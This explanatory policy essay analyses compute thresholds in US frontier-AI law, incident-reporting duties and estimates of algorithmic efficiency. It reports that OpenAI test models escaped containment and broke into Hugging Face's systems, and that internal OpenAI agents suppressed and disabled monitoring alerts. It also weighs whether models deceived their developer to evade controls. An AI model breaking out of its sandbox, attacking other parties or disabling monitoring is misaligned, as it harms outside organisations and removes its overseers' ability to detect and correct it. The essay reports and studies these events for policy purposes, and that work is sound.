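American rules for frontier models have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. It first appeared in the executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, and California, New York and Illinois later wrote it into law. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The states had written their laws for developers like OpenAI, but lawyers doubted that any state law required the company to report the break-in.

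### The executive order of 2023

Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. The order did not let the government block a model.

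The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not lower its total by switching to integer (whole-number) arithmetic, which many AI chips can do very quickly. The EU's AI Act counts only floating-point operations.

There were two further thresholds. One was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model could help someone design a pathogen with far less compute. Companies also had to report any large computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Officials would therefore have known where a run above the threshold could take place, even if nobody had announced one.

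No model had crossed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. The order therefore placed no burden on models already in use, and the government would learn about the next generation as companies planned it.

These numbers were provisional, and the order required the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and keep them up to date. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok 3, the first model known to have passed the threshold, came out the following month.

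### SB 1047 and the cost of training

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a California bill that used the same number but imposed much heavier duties. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The Attorney General could have sued them if they broke the rules and a model caused serious harm.

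Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a model also had to be expensive. It counted only if training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing would have cost more than $100 million at market prices. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate for a 10^26 run was $70 million. At that price a developer could have used

(100 / 70) × 10^26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

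before the bill applied. If the price of computing halved over two years, as it had tended to, the figure would double to about 2.9 × 10^26. A cost test acts like a compute threshold that rises by itself as computing gets cheaper. This protects smaller companies, but it also means that a model could drop out of the rules because chips had improved, even though the model was just as dangerous.

Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. That compute threshold is close to a third of 10^26, so the test would have worked much like the one-third rule the European Commission adopted a year later.

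From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation, so the state could have changed them without passing another law. If the agency had failed to act, the original definition would have stayed in place.

Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

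Newsom described a real weakness of compute thresholds. But it was an odd reason to reject the bill, since the veto left both large and small models unregulated. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold.

### SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

That law was SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The Governor of California (2025) presented it as building on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report favoured compute over other measures of cost, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other tests and to keep a way to revise the threshold.

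SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it later, as under the European rules.

SB 53 is less thorough about models that pass between companies. To count as a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or plan to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that took someone else's 10^26 model and trained it with another 5 × 10^25 operations would not qualify. SB 1047 would have covered that company if it had spent enough on the additional training. SB 53 also leaves open whether a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, a question the European guidelines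 address in detail.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about its new models and report certain incidents to the state. Stricter duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. A well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything would be exempt from these stricter duties, regardless of what it was training.

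Lawmakers narrowed the bill on its way through the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns:

- the revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million;
- models below the compute threshold dropped out of the bill;
- independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared;
- the Attorney General lost the power to adjust definitions by regulation.

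The California Legislature knew that this left a gap. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which may require further legislation. Newsom had made much the same point in his veto message.

| | Training compute | Financial test | Who could change the number |
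|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | None | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million, for the stricter duties | Legislature |

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the model of California's SB 53 and use the same threshold. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. The later amendments also removed a provision on distilled models. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, a year after California's.

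### Why state law did not clearly require a report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
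2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

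In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, applied this definition to the Hugging Face incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the analysis works for all three. The first three categories did not apply because nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited. The remaining category was deception, and each of its conditions was open to argument.

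The first condition is that the model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but the public accounts did not show whether the models tried to hide this. Arnold and Llerena think one could also read the events as models using every available means to finish a task. Deception usually implies some intention to mislead, which is hard to establish for an AI system.

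The second condition excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, and KQED treats that as enough for the exclusion to apply. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. As far as they knew, OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better, because the exclusion depends on what the test was designed to elicit. Under KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that went wrong during a test.

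Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The incident fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and almost any improvement in AI makes such an outcome slightly more likely. But there is a reasonable argument that the incident met the condition. SB 53's list of ways a model might cause a catastrophe includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control, and the incident involved both on a small scale. A court could decide that this demonstrated a higher risk, but a company's lawyer could honestly advise that it did not.

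California's officials took the narrower view. Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. The government therefore heard about this incident, but it could not know how many similar ones had gone unreported. KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed models escaping containment, but others may have had such incidents without disclosing them.

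Even a mandatory report might have added little information. A developer has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what else officials would have wanted to know, including how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether there had been earlier warning signs. The report would also have been confidential, because the California Legislature exempted such reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027.

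This is a serious weakness in a law that mainly exists to collect information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the problem the law was meant to solve. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed, so they need evidence about the risks. But under SB 53's definition, governments get most of this evidence only after somebody has been hurt.

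### The compute threshold and the incident definition

Under SB 53, what covered developers have to report depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. The compute threshold, the best-known feature of these laws, only determines which models and developers are covered, so it does not explain the missing report.

The doubts about whether OpenAI had to report the incident came from California's criteria for a reportable incident, not its compute threshold. If California had set the threshold at 10^25 operations and kept everything else, OpenAI would have had the same reporting duty, with the same doubts about deception and catastrophic risk. If California had kept 10^26 but required a report whenever a developer lost control of a model, even if nobody was harmed, OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 15 days.

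SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53 but a broader definition of a reportable incident. According to the California Legislature, developers would have had to report each "AI safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but the bill did not require deception or actual harm, and it did not exclude evaluations. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was a strong law, but by September, according to Pho, he was saying Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

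All this assumes that the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders cannot confirm this because OpenAI does not usually publish its training compute. Arnold and Llerena call both models frontier models, and their argument does not depend on how much compute OpenAI used.

Suppose a developer trained an equally capable model with 6 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, and it broke into a hospital's computers, causing a patient's death. SB 53 would not require a report, because every category of critical safety incident refers to a frontier model, and this model would not qualify as one. Such a case could well happen, since Anthropic has disclosed that it trained some of its Claude models with less than 10^26 operations. A better definition of an incident would not help unless California also changed which models the law covers.

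### California's response

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also argues OpenAI is a "public nuisance" for developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Neither article mentions a claim under SB 53.

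These older laws apply regardless of how much compute OpenAI used or whether anybody was injured. But Bonta can use them only after the event, and he has to persuade a court that the company behaved unfairly or dangerously. He also accused OpenAI of failing to give detailed information about dozens of other incidents. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that attorneys general from 15 states had also demanded transparency from the company.

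One fact in Bonta's complaint is closer to what SB 53 covers than the Hugging Face incident is. In October OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This looks more like a model subverting its developer's controls, and OpenAI was not describing a test. A developer would still have to decide whether such behaviour was deceptive and whether it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

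OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident, had strengthened its safeguards, and would work with Bonta's office on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

Newsom had already changed course in September, when he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the ability to shut models down (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November he released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. Under the main recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also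 limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), two of the recommendations would require companies to report more kinds of incident and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Only the broader reporting requirement would help with a case like Hugging Face, because a shorter deadline makes no difference if the developer can argue that the incident did not have to be reported.

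The recommendations could also make the compute threshold less important. The governor's office describes the proposed baseline standards as applying to all AI developers, which would cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Other recommendations, such as requiring proof that a model can be shut down in an emergency, are for developers of large systems, so the state would still need to define "large". Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI research, which training compute does not measure.

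To keep up with technology, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider the thresholds used elsewhere and whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply. The legislature would have to make any change. The required review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and that definition left it unclear whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported.

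Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report loss of control and model theft even when no harm results. More generally, they want reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. To limit the burden on companies, they suggest longer deadlines for less urgent incidents and more use of periodic reports. They would also give officials the power to revise the categories and to investigate. Some state laws restrict what officials can share with other governments, and Arnold and Llerena worry that important findings could end up "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

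Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on full incident reporting and a real power to shut models down.

### The dispute over 10^25

In Congress, the argument has been about the compute threshold itself. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, kept the threshold at 10^26 and would have required developers to put their models through a government testing programme before releasing them. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill by Anthropic that would lower the threshold to 10^25, the European figure.

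TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Under such a bill, exceeding even a low compute threshold would only subject a model to scrutiny, and the government would need evidence of danger to block it. Heim and Koessler had recommended roughly this two-step approach.

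David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, objected that 10^25 was no longer the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he accepts that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but says that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November. The leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks argued that smaller developers would bear the costs of compliance, which could give better-funded laboratories an advantage.

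Falling prices support his argument. If a dollar now buys twice as many operations as when Heim and Koessler made their estimates in 2024, the computing for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $3.5 million, which many start-ups could afford. Staff and failed experiments would add to the cost, but the price of computing will probably keep falling.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for now. Epoch counted only 12 developers worldwide with models at or above 10^25 in June 2025, and most software companies use other people's models rather than train their own. The number of developers has probably grown since then, and Sacks did say "eventually". His objection would be much weaker if the bill also had a test of company size. Under a revenue test like SB 53's, a start-up that trained a model above 10^25 would not take on the stricter duties until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

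The main argument for a lower threshold is that developers can now do more with the same compute. If the 7.5-fold improvement that Mertens and colleagues estimated also applied to the largest models, a model trained with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in late 2024 could match one that would have needed 10^26 in early 2023. That model would be above a threshold of 10^25 but below California's threshold of 10^26.

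Sacks compares a model with its current competitors, while this argument depends on comparing it with a fixed level of ability. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can be far behind the frontier and still be more capable than anything that existed when Biden chose 10^26. Whether it needs regulating depends on which comparison better reflects the danger. The fixed level seems more relevant to risks like help with making a biological weapon, because the weapon is no less deadly after a better model comes out. The comparison with other models matters more for cyberattacks, since defenders can use stronger models to find and repair weaknesses first.

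The extra cost would also be smaller for companies that sell their models in Europe, because they could reuse much of the work they already do for the European Commission. A start-up that sells only in the United States would have no such work to reuse.

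## Better algorithms and the Claude models trained below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less than 10^26. McCandlish helped establish scaling laws for language models in 2020. He still considers compute essential, but he now says that it tracks the pace of progress less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his statement.

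California's SB 53 would not count Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations as frontier models, though Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above that threshold. Anthropic wants lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25. It thinks it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so it expects the change to affect it more than most developers.

IT之家 also reports that McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on 10^26. This doesn't fit the lawyers' explanation, which was that California's definition of a reportable incident didn't cover it. Both could be true if OpenAI's models also fell below 10^26, which outsiders cannot confirm.

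### What the statement leaves out

McCandlish did not give figures for individual models or name the ones below 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that he later clarified that the totals include post-training. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted other compute, such as that used to generate synthetic data, which the European guidelines include if the data is private.

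Outside estimates had been higher. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about training compute, says he had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, using 8-bit arithmetic on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips. After McCandlish's statement he changed his guess to half as many chips and 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at half the speed. Together these changes cut his estimate to a quarter, or about 7.5 × 10^25 operations. A factor of two in that correction comes only from the change in assumed precision, which hardly matters for judging what the model can do.

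Estimating compute from training cost is no more precise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that meant $40 million at $4 per chip-hour, with H100s achieving 30% of their 16-bit speed, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. With $80 million at $2 per chip-hour and half the 8-bit speed, it would be about 1.4 × 10^26. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, so the estimate could fall anywhere from just above the European threshold to above the American one.

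Nesov thinks the statement probably covers several Opus models, and that Anthropic's larger Fable and Mythos models may well have used more than 10^26 operations in training. If so, the American threshold still applies to Anthropic's strongest models, but not to some that were at the frontier when they came out.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a model trained with a new method and 10^24 operations performs as well as one trained with an old method and 4 × 10^24. The new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of four, and the new model's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by that gain, or 4 × 10^24 operations. Developers can use the gain to reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both effects.

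The most direct way to test a better algorithm is to train models with the old and new methods and compare them, but few people can afford this at frontier scale. Most researchers instead collect published results, fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date, and calculate how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same score.

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231 of them. They started from DeepMind's formula for loss, which has one term for parameters (N) and one for training tokens (D), and let better methods stretch both:

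loss = A / (N × e^(a × t))^α + B / (D × e^(b × t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. A later model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really does, and a and b set how quickly these effective amounts grow. The formula omits DeepMind's constant E because the data were not enough to estimate it precisely. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

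Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that was good at predicting results left out of the fitting. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly factor of 6.3 to 1.8. People usually round the central estimate of 2.7 to three.

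That sort of rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times over nine years. Ho and colleagues were wary of this figure because no pair of models in their data showed a gain close to that size. They also found that extra compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms.

Newer models also tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. And the formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, calls this assumption "clearly false" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay. He cites a critique by Parker Whitfill suggesting that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

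### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments meant to identify which changes could account for a 22,000-fold improvement in algorithms. The experiments compared the transformer, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use, with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

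They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the procedure for adjusting parameters, and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a factor of 21.7, but the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9, evidently because some of the improvements overlapped.

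They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute for both. Because the transformer's advantage grew with scale, a study of small models would greatly underestimate the advantage at larger scales.

Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave three factors:

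- 352 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers;
- 3.7 for the Chinchilla finding about how to divide compute between parameters and data;
- 2.6 for everything else they included.

These multiply to about 3,360 before rounding, which is equivalent to 11.7 doublings of compute. The first two changes account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88%. Ho's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or many small improvements might explain the difference.

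The estimate extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs, which used less than 10^17 operations, so a small error in the slope would change it greatly. Another version of the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, on the ICML website, gives the total as 6,930.

If the general picture is right, large developers have gained much more from better algorithms than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues think the total gain since 2012 may be only about 20-fold at 10^16 operations. A regulator setting a threshold should therefore be careful about assuming that a compute saving measured in large models will let somebody train an equally capable small one.

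The measured rate also depends on the starting point. In a series of ever-larger modern models that all use the same methods, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. This is because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs increases with scale. Developers already used transformers and knew about Chinchilla when Biden set the threshold of 10^26 in October 2023, so any erosion of that threshold since then has to come from something newer.

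Better data is one candidate. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reported an experiment that paired each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with the public data from every year in that period. They trained models with up to 10^19 operations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

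This is a useful check because the researchers ran the comparisons themselves, but their models were far smaller than frontier models. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. On the other hand, they could test only public methods and data, and a company like Anthropic presumably has better ones.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites published estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three estimates between 3 and 4, including a guess by Amodei. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose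 staff have proposed an international limit on training.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, 2019–2025, small models, test scores | about 1.9 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, compared with LSTMs | about 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, loss | about 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, capability scores | about 6 times (10 and 20 by other methods) |
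| MIRI | Most efficient models, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16 or 60 times |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out post-training, which has since become a major source of improvement. The higher estimates also use capability or benchmark scores instead of loss. Developers can train a model towards the tests, so its scores may rise faster than its general ability.

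The choice of models matters too. For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI's study followed the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. This measures how quickly developers catch up with existing capabilities, which is easier than reaching them first. It is arguably the right measure for a regulator with a fixed threshold, whose concern is how soon somebody can reach a dangerous capability with too little compute to be noticed.

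But this method relies on very few models at each level. The median trend across levels was 16-fold a year, while an average using the author's own weights was 60-fold. A single pair of models can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

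The study also had to leave out proprietary models whose compute nobody could estimate well. In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the study's author acknowledged this weakness but expected the omission to make the estimate too low. McCandlish's statement somewhat supports that view, because it suggests that Anthropic's models were more efficient than outsiders had assumed.

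After reviewing most of these studies, Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho warns that he might give a different number on another day. As one check, he compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. It did much better on MMLU with the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. A rate of at least two or three times a year seems well supported, but there is little evidence for sustained rates far above 10.

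### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a government sets a compute threshold T because it is worried about what a model trained with that much compute can do. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the same capability needs only

T / g^t

For a threshold of 10^26, this gives:

| Years later | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
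| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

After three years at g = 3, a model could have the capability that worried the government and still fall below even the European threshold. The last column is a good reason not to extend a rate of 60 for long, because it implies that a developer could now match a 10^26 model of 2023 with about 1/700 of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.

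The same arithmetic suggests how a regulator in 2023 might have seen the recent Claude models. At g = 3, a model trained three years later with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, has 27 times as much effective compute. That is about 2.4 × 10^27 operations, or 24 times the threshold.

The formula assumes that g stays constant, that the gains apply equally at every scale, and that the developer has the best available methods. All three are doubtful. McCandlish expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could raise g even if training runs do not get much larger. Gundlach's results suggest that savings shrink as models get smaller, so the formula probably becomes too pessimistic as t grows. Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences between models from the same developer, which suggests that many models are well behind the best methods.

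Chips also get cheaper, so the price of a given capability falls faster than the compute it needs. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate for a 10^26 run was $70 million. If the price of computing halves every two years and g = 3, the same capability costs about $920,000 after three years. At g = 10 it costs about $25,000.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that a monitoring system must either start out broad or keep expanding to cover smaller amounts of compute. Barnett points out that this becomes infeasible at some point, for instance if a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model. A single H100, a data-centre chip, could perform about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year at 40% of its 16-bit speed. By the formula, it could train a model as capable as a 10^26 model in a year of running after about eight years of progress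 at g = 3, or four at g = 10. Those dates are probably too early, since they assume that gains found in very large models carry over to much smaller ones.

Barnett's proposed treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Governments could track the fairly small number of researchers able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips. Barnett acknowledges that it would be difficult to verify across borders and would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

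### Whether the frontier stays above the threshold

The usual reply is that better algorithms are available to the largest developers too. These developers typically combine an efficiency gain with more compute to train a much better model, and rarely use it to build last year's model for less money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. After three years at that rate, the largest run would use 125 times as much compute. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year (g = 3), it would have about 3,400 times as much effective compute, and a fixed threshold would be far below it.

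On this view, a threshold meant to catch the world's most capable models does not need to be lowered and may need to be raised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26. If gains from algorithms are larger at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, it should also be hard to overtake the biggest developers with a small training run.

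McCandlish's statement shows that this reply is only partly right. Some company's largest training run may always be above the threshold, but a company with better methods can be at the frontier without a run that large. The trend of fivefold growth describes the models that use the most compute, which are not always the most capable.

The reply also does not help a government worried about a particular capability. backslashN was concerned about plans for international agreements that would let developers publish better algorithms, on the theory that any cluster large enough to use them dangerously would be supervised. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller unsupervised clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on where the danger starts. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that new methods in 2026 reduced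 the compute needed by a factor of three. On those guesses, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match it.

### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

AI companies recognised early that raw compute would not capture improvements in algorithms. In their first safety frameworks, published in 2023 and 2024, the three leading companies tied new rounds of testing to effective compute. OpenAI planned to test again after a twofold increase, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold increase.

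A company following such a rule compares each model with the last one it tested. Suppose the previous model used 5 × 10^25 operations and the new one uses 6 × 10^25, with methods that are 3.5 times as efficient. Raw compute has risen only 20%, but effective compute has risen 4.2-fold, enough to trigger tests under all the early rules except Google DeepMind's. Because the trigger is a relative increase, it does not go out of date the way a fixed number does.

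However, it can require very frequent testing. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which means it doubles about every 3 months, quadruples every 6 and grows sixfold every 8. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, these intervals shorten to about 2, 4 and 5.5 months.

The efficiency gain is hard to work out. A company might measure each new method separately in small experiments and multiply the results. In Gundlach's experiments, this would have given 21.7 instead of the true 7.9. That is too high by a factor of 2.7, which is larger than OpenAI's whole trigger. Small experiments can also underestimate the gain, because some methods only show their full benefit at large scale. To measure the gain properly, a company would have to train a frontier-sized model with its old methods, which would be very expensive and produce a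 model it had no other use for.

Post-training is even harder to convert into effective compute. Anthropic assumed in its policy that post-training added a factor of three a year, but it called this an informal estimate and, according to Epoch AI's essay, gave no reasoning for it. The measured gain also depends on which older method is the baseline, so two companies with identical models could report different amounts of effective compute.

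A company can tolerate these problems if it only needs a rough signal for when to run its own tests, and it can always test more often than the rule requires. They are more serious for a law. To check raw compute, a regulator needs to know how many chips ran and for how long. To check effective compute, it would also need to understand the developer's most valuable trade secrets and agree on a baseline.

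### Limits on pre-training loss

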